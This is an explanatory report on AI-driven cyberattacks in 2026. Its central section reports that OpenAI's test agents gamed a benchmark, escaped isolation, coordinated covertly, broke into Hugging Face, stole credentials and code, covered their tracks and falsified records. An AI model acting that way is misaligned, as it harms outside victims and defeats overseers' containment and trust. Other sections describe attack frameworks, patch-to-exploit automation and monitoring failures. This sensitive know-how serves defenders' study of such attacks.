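Security specialists have already published several agent frameworks, so an attacker doesn't have to build one. Penetration testers want software that can explore a network, try known weaknesses and adapt when an attempt fails. HexStrike connects a language model to a large collection of existing security tools, and Strix finds vulnerabilities and checks that they are real. Both are open source, so anyone can read, copy and change their code.

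Attackers can use the same software as security testers without changing it. A tester has a contract with the system's owner, but the program can't verify that. Its developers can ask users to confirm that they have permission, but a criminal can lie or delete the question from the code. For years, criminals have also used pirated copies of Cobalt Strike, an older commercial program that testers use to imitate intruders.

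Ready-made tools also spare attackers the work of building a framework, which Klein considered the hardest part of the espionage system. Google's September report describes a group, which Google linked to China, that used Gemini to design an agent that would carry out early reconnaissance by itself. The group never finished the framework, and Google disabled the accounts and other assets involved. Such a group could instead download a working tool.

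Attackers used agent software against cloud accounts in 2026. Vectra AI's *AWS Compromised by AI Agents in Minutes* mentions Strix's automated search for vulnerabilities and says state-sponsored attackers were using purpose-built agent tools. In October, Google Threat Intelligence Group warned about intruders using ARTEX and similar testing frameworks. Dekel and Fakterman (2026), in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, tracked several campaigns in which attackers used autonomous agents to break into more than one kind of platform. The agents relied on standard tools but left distinctive traces.

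The clearest published record of such a tool inside AWS concerns CyberStrikeAI, another agent framework for security testing. Elastic Security Labs' *CyberStrikeAI hit AWS* uses CloudTrail logs to trace an intrusion across eight identities in four accounts over 16 days. At one point the intruder made 56 API requests in 141 milliseconds.

That is one request every 2.5 milliseconds, far too fast for a language model to have read each response before choosing the next request. Ordinary code must have sent the requests as a batch, which either the model or a person could have started. The burst is therefore poor evidence of AI reasoning, though it is good evidence that the requests were automated.

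The 16 days matter at least as much for the victim as the 141 milliseconds. No person could have interrupted the burst, but the victim had more than two weeks to notice it in the logs and cancel the stolen identities. A fast attack can still last a long time, so a defender who misses the first few minutes may be able to prevent most of the harm.

Publishing agents for security testing helps defenders too. Companies that can't afford specialists can test themselves, and researchers can run the same tool in a laboratory to learn what traces it leaves. After the CyberStrikeAI intrusion, Elastic published indicators of compromise and wrote two detection rules based on the intrusion. An attacker can change an open-source tool to avoid such rules, although many won't bother while the unmodified version keeps working.

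### Disagreement over full autonomy

Security companies disagree about whether an AI agent has run a whole attack without human direction. In July, *AI agent ran a full ransomware attack solo, Sysdig says* (Constantin, 2026) described an operation that Sysdig calls JadePuffer. Ransomware locks a victim's data until the victim pays. Sysdig presented JadePuffer as the first ransomware attack that an AI agent planned and carried out from start to finish with nobody directing it.

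Two months later, according to SiliconANGLE, Google said it had not seen fully autonomous attack pipelines used against real targets. CyberInsider reports a narrower claim, that Google had not seen attackers run a fully autonomous process for finding and exploiting zero-days. The two companies contradict each other only if SiliconANGLE's version is right, because an agent can carry out ransomware attacks using known flaws. They may also have seen different attacks.

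Gizmodo's *Silicon Valley’s AI Agent Push Has Been Paying Off* quotes Google's September report as saying that attackers were creating systems able to make decisions "without the need for human oversight". That description fits the scanning and collecting in the six-hour case, but the attacker chose the aim and supplied the playbooks. Rating each stage separately, as with XBOW, removes most of the disagreement. By 16 November Google was more emphatic, and its Threat Intelligence Group announced in the title of its next tracker that agentic activity had crossed "a significant threshold".

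### Where the figures come from

Almost all of these figures come from companies that sell protection against the attacks they describe. Google sells Mandiant's investigations and its own security products, Sygnia responds to incidents for a fee, and Sysdig, Elastic and Palo Alto Networks sell software that detects intruders. These companies have a commercial reason to publish their fastest and strangest cases. They also have the best evidence, because victims rarely share their logs with outsiders, and excluding everything vendors publish would leave very little.

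A bigger problem is that the published cases are not a representative sample of attacks, because the missing cases are not missing at random. A case becomes public only if the victim notices the intrusion, calls in a company that publishes research, and lets it publish the findings. The investigators must also recognise that the attacker used AI.

Some intrusions last longer than the victim keeps logs. Google Cloud's *Announcing M-Trends 2026* notes that intruders using the BRICKSTORM malware stayed in victims' systems for nearly 400 days, whereas companies commonly keep logs for 90. Investigators then can't see how the intruder got in, let alone whether an AI agent helped. An agent that sends hundreds of requests in a burst is also easier to notice than a person working slowly, so AI attacks could look like a larger share of the total than they are.

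Other gaps could hide attackers' use of agents. The DFIR Report learned of its case because the attacker left a server open, and in Unit 42's case the attacker talked. A more careful attacker would have left neither clue, so some intrusions that look like ordinary human work may have involved agents. The published reports also omit failed attacks. The three reports could look the same whether agents broke into three of 1,000 well-run cloud accounts or all three of the accounts they tried.

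Decoy systems avoid part of this problem because they record every visitor, including those who fail. *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes* (Faisal, 2026) describes a server that AWS set up to look like a source of cloud credentials. An agent chose the tool offering credentials 348 milliseconds after reading the descriptions of the available tools, and had tested the fake credentials within ten seconds. It went on to take 94 actions in 12.7 minutes, about one every eight seconds, without a syntax error. That pace is consistent with a model reading each result before acting.

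The decoy allowed a cleaner measurement of speed than most real cases do, but AWS had designed it to be attractive and easy to enter, so it can't show how the agent would have fared against an account with narrow permissions. AWS also reported that attacks on AI software had risen by 800% in 2026. That could reflect more attackers, more AI software to attack or more decoys recording attacks, and the starting number was probably small.

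The broadest evidence comes from Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), which draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations during 2025. In announcing the report, Google Cloud said that AI was not the direct cause of that year's breaches and that the vast majority of successful intrusions still came from basic human and organisational failures. Mandiant sees only the incidents it investigates, but it would have more to gain from a frightening conclusion.

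The 2025 figures can't rule out a rapid change in 2026. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, said in September that his working assumption was that "all threat actors are using AI in some capacity". That would include a criminal who asks a chatbot to translate an email as well as one who runs a team of agents. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) reported that he also expects criminals to move towards attacks that are "faster than we can respond to". The published cases make that plausible, but estimating how common such attacks are would require a count that includes failed attacks.

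## The intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's test agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and copied private data and source code. Nobody had told them to attack an outside company. Both companies investigated, so the evidence includes Hugging Face's logs and the agents' reasoning, a combination not available for the espionage campaign or the AWS takeover.

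### How a test became an attack

The agents were working on ExploitGym, the benchmark in which a model has to exploit a particular vulnerability and retrieve a flag as proof. Some of the tasks are probably impossible. In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI wrote that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Many agents had enough computing budget to run for days, and the longer they worked on a hopeless task, the more likely they were to look for a way to cheat.

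The agents got round the controls OpenAI relied on to keep them offline and apart from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate, and the rest ran the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

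Nobody had designed this multi-agent system. The agents sometimes interfered with each other, as decentralised agents had when Unit 42 tried them, but some began to act as supervisors, handing out jobs and telling others to wait. METR found that nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work originating with a single coordinator. Some agents ran experiments to help the others, even though doing so could ruin their own chances of passing.

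The agents had already worked out how to produce correct flags without exploiting anything. They did not submit them because they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected a scorer to check how they had obtained each flag. METR understands that OpenAI was not running that check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags. Instead, they looked for information about the scorer and guessed that Hugging Face might hold records of other models' attempts.

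METR concluded that the agents were trying more to learn how the scorer worked than to steal answers, while OpenAI puts more weight on the search for answers. On either account, the agents chose Hugging Face based on a guess about what it stored. A company that considers only which criminals or spies would want its data could overlook this kind of attack.

METR's figures are approximate. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, and OpenAI set the dates they could examine. They had about 1,300 records of agents' work, many millions of tokens long. They had to delegate most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. Agents also falsified small parts of about 7% of the records, apparently as experiments. Hugging Face's logs are separate evidence that the intrusion happened, but they can't confirm METR's account of the motive.

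### Exposed credentials and two ways in

On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset on Hugging Face's site. It confirmed that the accounts could upload files and shared the credentials with the other agents. An automatic search for credentials in public datasets might have found them first. GitHub used a similar search to spot Unit 42's leaked AWS keys.

The leaked credentials mattered partly because the agents had trouble getting accounts of their own. Hugging Face sometimes rejected them as bots, and OpenAI has seen no sign that they managed to register. A human criminal could probably have opened an account in minutes, so cancelling the credentials would have hindered these agents more than it would most criminals.

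Agents in earlier OpenAI experiments had used other exposed Hugging Face credentials on 13 and 26 May. *AI Agents Infiltrated Hugging Face Months Before Hack* (Cross, 2026) presents this as two months of probing before the main attack. OpenAI says the 26 May activity was part of unrelated research and has found no evidence connecting it to the July intrusion.

The agents entered Hugging Face's internal systems through the servers that process users' datasets. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), a forensic timeline published on 27 July, describes two ways in. Early on 11 July, an agent uploaded a dataset that made a server return its own private files, including credentials for live systems. Eleven and a half hours later, another agent used a different flaw to run commands on a server.

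Hugging Face initially described both flaws as ways to run code, but OpenAI later reconstructed the intrusion and reported that the first flaw only exposed files. Either flaw would have done less harm if Hugging Face had processed strangers' datasets on isolated machines that held no valuable credentials.

### The spread through internal systems

The agents eventually ran commands on 41 of these servers. As at Marlow Parcels, they obtained short-lived credentials from the metadata service, and they also took full control of at least one underlying machine. Around midnight on 11 July, they used a stolen credential to enter the tool that manages access to Hugging Face's clusters, the groups of machines that run its services. The tool listed about 54 destinations. The agents had administrator rights on more than one cluster within 13 hours of first running a command.

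Mistakes in Hugging Face's permissions made the intrusion much easier. Delinea's *Every credential was a read* quotes the company's admission that "one stolen system credential was therefore cluster-admin everywhere". The security company Anzenna notes that the agent took over two clusters within a second, because the clusters shared an identity with administrator rights. A separate identity with narrow permissions for each cluster would have forced the agents to find another way into the second one.

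One agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, obtained a server's temporary credentials and tried to read the cluster's stored secrets, but it didn't have permission. Other agents had stronger credentials and got further, so the permissions protected the secrets only from agents with weaker ones.

The agents then stole credentials for the company's private network, messaging system and code repositories. They downloaded four private repositories and some private datasets. One agent proposed a change to private code, but the proposal was closed without being added to the product. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets that users download.

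noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* breaks down the logged actions by day. The last column of the table lists general controls that could have helped.

| Date in July | Logged actions | Main activity | A control that could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3,779 | Leaving the test and setting up an outside base | Stronger isolation at OpenAI |
| 10 | 1,135 | Reconnaissance | Finding and cancelling exposed credentials |
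| 11 | 7,677 | Moving through clusters and networks | Isolated dataset servers and narrower permissions |
| 12 | 3,892 | Reaching the internal network and source code | Separate logins for each system |
| 13 | 1,130 | Exfiltration, keeping access and covering tracks | Limits and alarms on outgoing data |

The agents took more than a quarter of the 17,613 actions before they entered Hugging Face's internal systems. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* (2026), an animated replay of the attack, begins on a third party's machine that the agents used as a base.

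CyberScoop wrote that no step in the attack was novel and that the changes were in speed and the number of attempts. The log supports the point about the number of attempts better than the one about speed. It shows an average of one action every 22 seconds over four and a half days, whereas the lone agent in AWS's decoy acted about every eight seconds. The log may be incomplete, and the agents spent much of their time reasoning, exchanging messages and working on other ways to cheat. Their main advantage seems to have been that hundreds of them kept trying and each could build on what the others had found.

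### What Hugging Face noticed

Hugging Face's defences detected the attack but didn't alert a person in time. The company uses language models to sort through security alerts, and its system correctly linked several ambiguous signals to a single attack. According to Anzenna, the system then failed to raise the alert's priority, so nobody on call heard about it. The busiest day of the intrusion was a Saturday.

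Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on Monday 13 July, after they had taken the source code and the attack had already weakened greatly. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents had stopped at the same moment, including all 11 that METR's analysis identified as the main coordinators. METR thinks an outside process probably shut them down but doesn't know which one. The incident therefore doesn't show how well Hugging Face could have removed a group of agents still at full strength.

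Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that an autonomous agent system had run the attack from start to finish. The company inferred this from thousands of small actions spread across many short-lived machines. It didn't know which model the agents used, but suggested either a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or an open-weight model. OpenAI's records later confirmed that agents had carried out the attack, although most of them ran a model that fit neither description. Investigators who infer AI use from traces can rarely check their conclusion so directly.

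### Why the investigators used GLM 5.2

Hugging Face wanted AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, and first tried leading models through commercial services. The requests contained large amounts of real attack material, and the providers' safeguards blocked them because the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

Hugging Face switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, and ran it on its own machines. Agents using the model rebuilt the timeline, listed the credentials that the intruders had touched and separated real damage from decoy activity. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model in-house also kept the stolen credentials in the logs out of other companies' systems.

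Safeguards also blocked some of METR's work when it used GPT-5.6 Sol to study the attack, until OpenAI turned them off for the investigators. METR could ask OpenAI for help, while Hugging Face was dealing with an emergency and didn't yet know that OpenAI was involved. The training organisation SANS argued that security chiefs would recognise this obstacle more readily than any other part of the incident.

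Hugging Face advises defenders to prepare for an attack by choosing and testing a model they can run themselves, and says it isn't arguing against safeguards on commercial models. Its experience suggests that defenders don't need the strongest model for this work. GLM 5.2 averaged only 11 of 32 steps in AISI's simulated attack, but reading an intruder's log is easier than breaking into a network. However, Hugging Face hasn't published an error rate, and METR found that its own AI analysts overlooked data and invented differences between datasets. A smaller company might also have to rent the hardware that Hugging Face already had.

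### What OpenAI missed

OpenAI had its first clear warning two weeks before the intrusion. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the company's research network. Staff traced the scanning to an ExploitGym test and found that the agents were using an improvised message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on-call staff decided not to stop the test.

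The agents' heavy traffic then brought down an internal software service on 4 July. The next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator rights over it. OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaw they had used. It resumed the tests on 7 July, and by 8 July the agents were communicating again.

OpenAI says its incident response leaders hadn't understood the significance of the message board. Staff seem to have treated the episode as a flaw in one piece of software. Fixing that flaw changed neither the agents' tendency to look for another way out nor the impossible tasks that encouraged it.

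Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't realise that its own agents were responsible. It contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether the intruder had taken any of OpenAI's data.

On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual requests involving identities in its research systems. Agents were now attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert. In that time, agents had used stolen credentials to read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets in an OpenAI store. An intruder this fast can do a lot of damage while people are still investigating an alert.

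On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. They asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that it had already cancelled two during its own investigation (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). Hugging Face had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI (2026) publicly disclosed its agents' role on 21 July.

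OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but OpenAI expanded the system after learning what the agents had done, which makes the past attack easier to catch than an unfamiliar one. An alert also helps only if staff respond by stopping the test, which they did not do after the alert on 27 June. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

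### What the companies had to rebuild

Hugging Face closed both ways in, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. It also began replacing other secrets as a precaution and advised its users to replace their access tokens. Cross reports that the attack forced it to rebuild about a third of its systems, but Hugging Face's disclosure doesn't include that figure. The company changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day.

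OpenAI had to rebuild a cluster, a database and storage in its research systems. Responders deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and OpenAI stopped running the research model on 25 July. Removing the intruders took more than cancelling a few credentials because agents had left keys and tools where later agents could find them. On 19 July, agents running a different unreleased model used such leftovers to regain administrator rights.

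### Whether criminals could do the same

OpenAI warns that attackers "will refine and distill offensive agent collectives" and calls these collectives a credible near-term threat to companies. It expects their attacks to be more sophisticated than this one. The intrusion shows that a large group of agents can break into a real company without human direction. Whether criminals could soon do the same depends on how much they would need what only OpenAI had.

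The biggest difference is probably the research model, which OpenAI has locked away and criminals can't download. An agent running GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model of similar scale, repeated the attack that ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, but an agent running the research model had already carried it out. The incident therefore doesn't show that the public model could have found the way in by itself. A rival model could still reach that level. Kimi K3, whose files anyone can download, completed AISI's simulated attack in one of ten attempts.

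OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous requests. A criminal using a commercial model would have to get past them, while someone running an open-weight model could remove them. OpenAI also found that the instructions it gives its public products can make an agent more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside its task. That is reassuring about accidents but has little bearing on criminals, who would write instructions that encourage the attack.

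Computing costs are harder to judge. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and neither it nor METR says what they cost. AISI's test runs of 100 million tokens cost about $85 each with Claude Opus 4.6. If each of the 700 attacking agents had used that many tokens at the same price, the total would have been about $60,000. A criminal who demands $500,000 from a victim might consider that worthwhile. The true cost could be far higher, because OpenAI gave some agents much larger budgets than its customers can buy.

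A criminal might also need fewer agents. OpenAI's agents spent days on schemes to fool a scorer, and a few of them made the discoveries that let the rest into Hugging Face. A criminal could give a smaller group the right goal from the start. It is unclear how much smaller the group could be, because those few discoveries may have depended on a large number of attempts.

OpenAI writes that its agents attacked "hardened production environments", but Hugging Face has admitted to overbroad permissions and a failed alert. Both problems are common, so many companies could be vulnerable to a similar group of agents. The problems are avoidable, though, and the incident can't show how the agents would have fared against a company without them.

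The security company Sophos called the incident "more of a containment story than an attacker story", but also described it as the best real-world example of an end-to-end autonomous attack. OpenAI has some interest in emphasising the danger to every company, since the failure began in its own test and it recommends wider use of AI for defence. Its basic warning is still reasonable, but the incident is much weaker evidence for the prediction that criminals' attacks will soon be more sophisticated than those of a leading laboratory's unreleased model.

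Large groups of agents may also be easier to notice. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* points out that their trial and error fills the victim's logs, which can expose the attack or hide its most important steps. At Hugging Face, this activity helped the system detect the attack, but the detection was of little use while the alert went unread.

### Similar incidents at other laboratories

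Other companies' models have also attacked real systems during tests. Anthropic disclosed four such incidents between July and September 2026, and Security Arsenal (2026) reports that the fourth involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic explained that it had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had recklessly discounted evidence that their targets were real. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, August 2026; The Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI*, September 2026).

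## Automated attacks built from software patches

The agents that broke into Hugging Face had to find its flaws themselves. Attackers can often skip much of that work by waiting for a patch, which shows where the flaw is before many systems have been updated. On 16 November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described exploit_agent, a multi-agent system that turned patches into attacks without a person approving the steps. The discovery is good evidence that attackers have automated this work, but much weaker evidence of how often the attacks succeed.

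### What a patch reveals

A web application may contain hundreds of thousands of lines of code, and a patch may change only a few of them. Anyone who has both versions can compare them to find the change. If the vendor added a check on uploaded files, for example, the old version probably accepted some files it should have refused. An attacker who works out the flaw can exploit it on any system that still runs the old version.

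Vendors can't keep the change secret, because their customers need the new code. In Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026), Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, pointed out that a patch is public at once but "only protects you once you've installed it". Marlow Parcels had left its tracking website unpatched for three weeks, which gave attackers that long to study the patch and use it in an attack. Larger companies can take longer because they test patches first and have a backlog of others to install.

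Google believes that attackers may find it more efficient to use language models on patched flaws than to search for zero-days, according to *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026). A patch leaves a limited amount of material to examine, whereas a search for an unknown flaw may have to cover the whole program and find nothing. But every customer who installs the patch is one fewer target, so an exploit is worth most in the first days after the patch's release.

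When a cloud provider runs a service itself, customers avoid this race because the provider fixes the flaw for everyone at once. Markovic (2026) notes in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* that cloud providers often fix flaws found by AI without creating a public record.

### How exploit_agent worked

Google found exploit_agent on a server that its operator had left open to the internet. The operator had connected the agent to several language models, some leading and some running on local machines. The agent compared the code of popular web applications before and after each patch to find the flaw that the patch had removed. It then wrote an exploit and ran it (Markovic, 2026, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*).

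People still built the system and gave it access to the models. It then ran without human help from the release of a patch to the attempted break-in, so that part of the operation rates as fully autonomous.

It is less clear whether an agent or a person controlled the later stages. The server also held scripts that either could have run, for exploring a victim's internal network, guessing passwords and installing web shells, which are small programs that let an intruder control a website remotely. One script deleted web shells that rival attackers had planted. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, writes that no human was in the loop "at any stage of the intrusion". In the passage he quotes, however, Google claims only that attackers fully automated the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities.

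The server held data stolen from victims, so at least some of the operator's attacks worked. Kelli Vanderlee, an analyst at Google, told Information Age that the attacker had used language models to gain access to organisations. But Otto, Markovic and Riley don't give the number of victims, the success rate or the time from patch to attack. Some of the stolen data may have come from guessed passwords instead of exploit_agent's exploits. A comment in the system's configuration file called it a "pilot", so the operator may still have been testing it.

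Traces on the server suggested that the operator was mainly interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Google did not name a group or country, but linked the operation to Russian speakers because of Russian comments in the code, including an instruction to enter the keys for the AI models "right here, not in the chat". That sounds like a coding assistant addressing its user, so a model may have written the file for someone talking to it in Russian. Still, anyone can ask a model to write in Russian, and the operator could have copied the system from somebody else. Anthropic had stronger evidence for linking the 2025 espionage campaign to China.

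Installing the patch before the system finished its exploit would have blocked this route, although nobody outside the investigation can say how much time defenders had. Narrow permissions would have limited what an intruder could reach from a compromised website. The operator's speed also had a drawback. Google says attackers' current agent frameworks "trade stealth for velocity", leaving traffic and code that defenders can recognise.

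### In what sense it was the first

Attackers were running exploits without human approval long before language models existed. In January 2003 the Slammer worm, a program that copied itself from server to server, infected most of the vulnerable servers on the internet within about ten minutes. Microsoft had released a patch six months earlier. The worm spread automatically, but a person had written its only exploit. Vulnerability scanners are also limited, because someone has to add a test for each new flaw.

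As early as 2016, computer systems found, exploited and patched software flaws without human help in a contest held by the US defence research agency DARPA. The organisers wrote the software for the contest, so no real company was at risk.

Otto's description of exploit_agent as the first cyberattack run end to end by AI is open to dispute, partly because of two cases reported in July 2026. Sysdig attributed one of them, the JadePuffer ransomware attack, to an agent acting alone. AI agents also carried out the other, the Hugging Face intrusion, though no attacker had set them their goal.

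Vanderlee's claim is narrower and easier to defend. She called it "the first example that we identified" of an attacker using language models to automate finding the vulnerability, writing the exploit and using it to break in. Another attacker may have done this earlier without being noticed.

"Discovery" also means less here than it does for a zero-day, because the vendor had already found the flaw and the system only had to work out what the vendor had fixed. Attackers had been moving towards this for some time. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that APT45, a North Korean group, had sent a model thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse published vulnerabilities and check exploits for them. The main advance in exploit_agent was connecting that analysis directly to attacks.

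### Attacks within days of disclosure

In late August 2026, attackers combined two zero-days in PaperCut, a program that companies use to manage printers. Security researchers used language models to build working exploits within a day of the flaws' disclosure. According to Riley, a new campaign began four days after disclosure and hit hundreds of organisations. Investigators believe its operators also used language models to build their exploits. In one victim's network, the intruder took control of the central system for managing accounts within minutes.

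Exploiting a flaw within four days of its disclosure doesn't prove that attackers used AI, because skilled people could already work this fast on a valuable target. In February, attackers took no more than four days to exploit a newly disclosed flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, and five more groups had joined in by the seventh day. An AI research agent had found the flaw for defenders, but Google did not attribute the attackers' speed to AI in its published findings. Automation may matter more for the many less valuable flaws that nobody would have spent four days on.

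Many AI-written exploits also fail. On 21 October, developers released patches for two flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. Hundreds of purported exploits appeared within days, but most didn't work. Google thinks AI probably generated many of them, and complained of exploits "that are claimed to work but don't". Defenders waste time checking whether each one is a real threat. Attackers could waste time on them too, as they did on Claude's invented findings in the espionage campaign. A system like exploit_agent can reduce this waste by running each exploit and checking the result, but each failed attempt on a live website may alert its owner.

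A few working exploits can do serious harm. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reports that by 28 October, attackers had used the PHP flaws, known as PHP2Shell, to compromise 24 firewalls in attacks across four countries. In another attack, which showed signs of an AI agent, intruders reached password data and login secrets at a European government body (*PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity*, The Hacker News, 2026).

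### The criminal zero-day of May 2026

Attackers who want a zero-day have no patch to learn from. On 11 May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first case of an attacker using a zero-day exploit that the group believes AI helped to develop. Several prominent criminals were planning together to use it against many victims at once. Google told the software's vendor about the flaw and thinks this may have prevented the attack.

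The flaw was in a popular open-source tool for managing computers through a web page. The exploit let an intruder skip two-factor authentication, the extra check after a password, but it still required a valid username and password. Cancelling stolen credentials would therefore have stopped the attack even without a patch, and keeping the tool off the public internet would also have helped.

Google has "high confidence" that a model helped the criminals find the flaw and write the exploit. The script contained long explanatory notes, detailed help menus and tidy textbook formatting. It also listed a severity score that a model had apparently made up. The score is probably the best of these signs, because experts normally publish one when they disclose a flaw, and a criminal keeping a flaw secret has little reason to rate it.

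These traces help show who wrote the script, but not who found the flaw. To judge whether AI found the flaw, Google relies more on the type of mistake. The developer had built a wrong assumption about whom to trust into the program's logic. Conventional testing tools tend to miss such mistakes because they mostly look for crashes and known dangerous patterns, while a language model can notice that the code contradicts its developer's intention. But a skilled person could notice this too, and then ask a model to write the script. AI probably wrote at least part of the exploit, but its role in finding the flaw is less certain.

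### Why more zero-days need not mean more AI

Google's data show more attacks on both unknown and known flaws in 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* summarises separate data from VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited vulnerabilities but counts different things from Google.

| Measure | What it counts | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
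| Google, zero-days | Flaws attacked before a patch was public | 8 a month | 11 a month, with 22 in August |
| Google, all exploited flaws | Unknown and known flaws seen in attacks | 127 in the year | 141 from January to August |
| VulnCheck, median time to exploit | Days from a flaw's publication to its known exploitation | 120 | 80 in the first half |
| VulnCheck, earliest attacks | Share of exploited flaws attacked by the day of publication | 28.93% | 23.43% in the first half |

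The 22 zero-days in August were nearly three times the monthly average for 2025, but one month can be misleading. Otto says the average of 11 a month covers the earlier months of 2026, but Google's data ran to the end of August, so the average probably includes August. If so, the other seven months averaged only about nine, barely more than in 2025.

The number of exploited zero-days also varies from year to year without any obvious effect of AI. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counted 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. At 11 a month, 2026 would end with about 132, well above all three, so the increase is probably real, but it could have several causes.

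One possible cause of the higher zero-day count is that attackers combine flaws. Charrier and colleagues found that some attacks in 2025 used three or more zero-days to reach a single goal, which raised the count without adding attacks. The PaperCut attackers likewise needed two flaws. Another possible cause is the market for spyware. In 2025, Google attributed more zero-days to commercial surveillance companies than to traditional state espionage groups for the first time in its records. These companies sell access to customers who could not find such flaws themselves.

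Google's count also depends on detection, because it includes only the zero-days that somebody notices and discloses. Defenders who search their logs more thoroughly, perhaps with AI, would find more of them even if attackers used no more than before. Attackers who hide better lower the count. Investigators also rarely learn how an attacker found a flaw, and even in the May case they had to infer it. Better evidence would be a rise concentrated in the kinds of flaw that models find more easily than older tools do.

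The figures for patched flaws fit the exploit_agent case more closely. Google's researchers suggest that these flaws account for most of the growth in exploitation. Subtracting the zero-days from Google's totals leaves about three patched flaws a month in 2025 and six to seven in 2026. Attacks on patched flaws roughly doubled, while zero-days rose by less than half. In absolute numbers, the two contributed about equally to the monthly increase. This rough calculation assumes Google used the same definitions for both counts.

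Defenders' use of AI could also have contributed to the increase. Half of the flaws that Google thinks AI discovered let an attacker run code on the victim's system, compared with 26% of other flaws. When researchers use AI to find more serious flaws and vendors patch them, attackers have more useful patches to study.

### Time to exploit

VulnCheck measures time to exploit from the publication of a flaw's CVE record, its standard entry in a public catalogue. The median time fell from 120 days to 80, which suggests that attackers are exploiting disclosed flaws sooner. But it could also fall without attackers working faster. As vendors disclose more flaws each month, recent flaws make up a larger share of those available to attack, so a newly exploited flaw will tend to be younger.

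The share of exploited flaws attacked on or before the day of publication fell over the same period. This is compatible with Google's higher count of zero-days because VulnCheck's figures end in June, before the August peak, and a share can fall while the number rises if attacks on older flaws grow faster. The two companies also measure from different starting points. If a vendor releases a patch before the CVE record appears, an attack built from that patch could count as early exploitation for VulnCheck but not as a zero-day for Google.

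VulnCheck also found that attackers exploited roughly 200 flaws within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, and that this early exploitation had held steady. But Google's count of newly disclosed vulnerabilities rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Attackers seem to have used only a small share of the new flaws, as Google had seen attacks on one in 431 of those disclosed in 2026. However, a company deciding which patches to install first can't know in advance which flaws will be attacked.

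## Finding and fixing flaws with AI before attackers do

Anthropic's Project Glasswing is the best-documented attempt to use AI to find flaws before attackers do. As of 2 November, Anthropic's Claude models had flagged 37,966 suspected flaws in open-source software, according to the company's public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). To Anthropic's knowledge, the maintainers (the people who look after the code) had fixed 629 of them. Most of the delay comes from work that people still have to do, such as checking reports and preparing patches.

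### What Claude found

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 with 11 other organisations, including AWS, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation (Anthropic, 2026). It gave these organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, which it withheld from the public for fear of misuse. About 50 partners took part at first, and in June Anthropic announced about 150 more in over 15 countries (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

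The partners searched their own software, while Anthropic searched more than 1,000 open-source projects. Within about a month, the partners had found over 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser. Cornelißen points out in *Glasswing* (2026) that partners' fixes to their own software don't appear in Anthropic's public records. Outsiders can therefore measure only the open-source part of the project.

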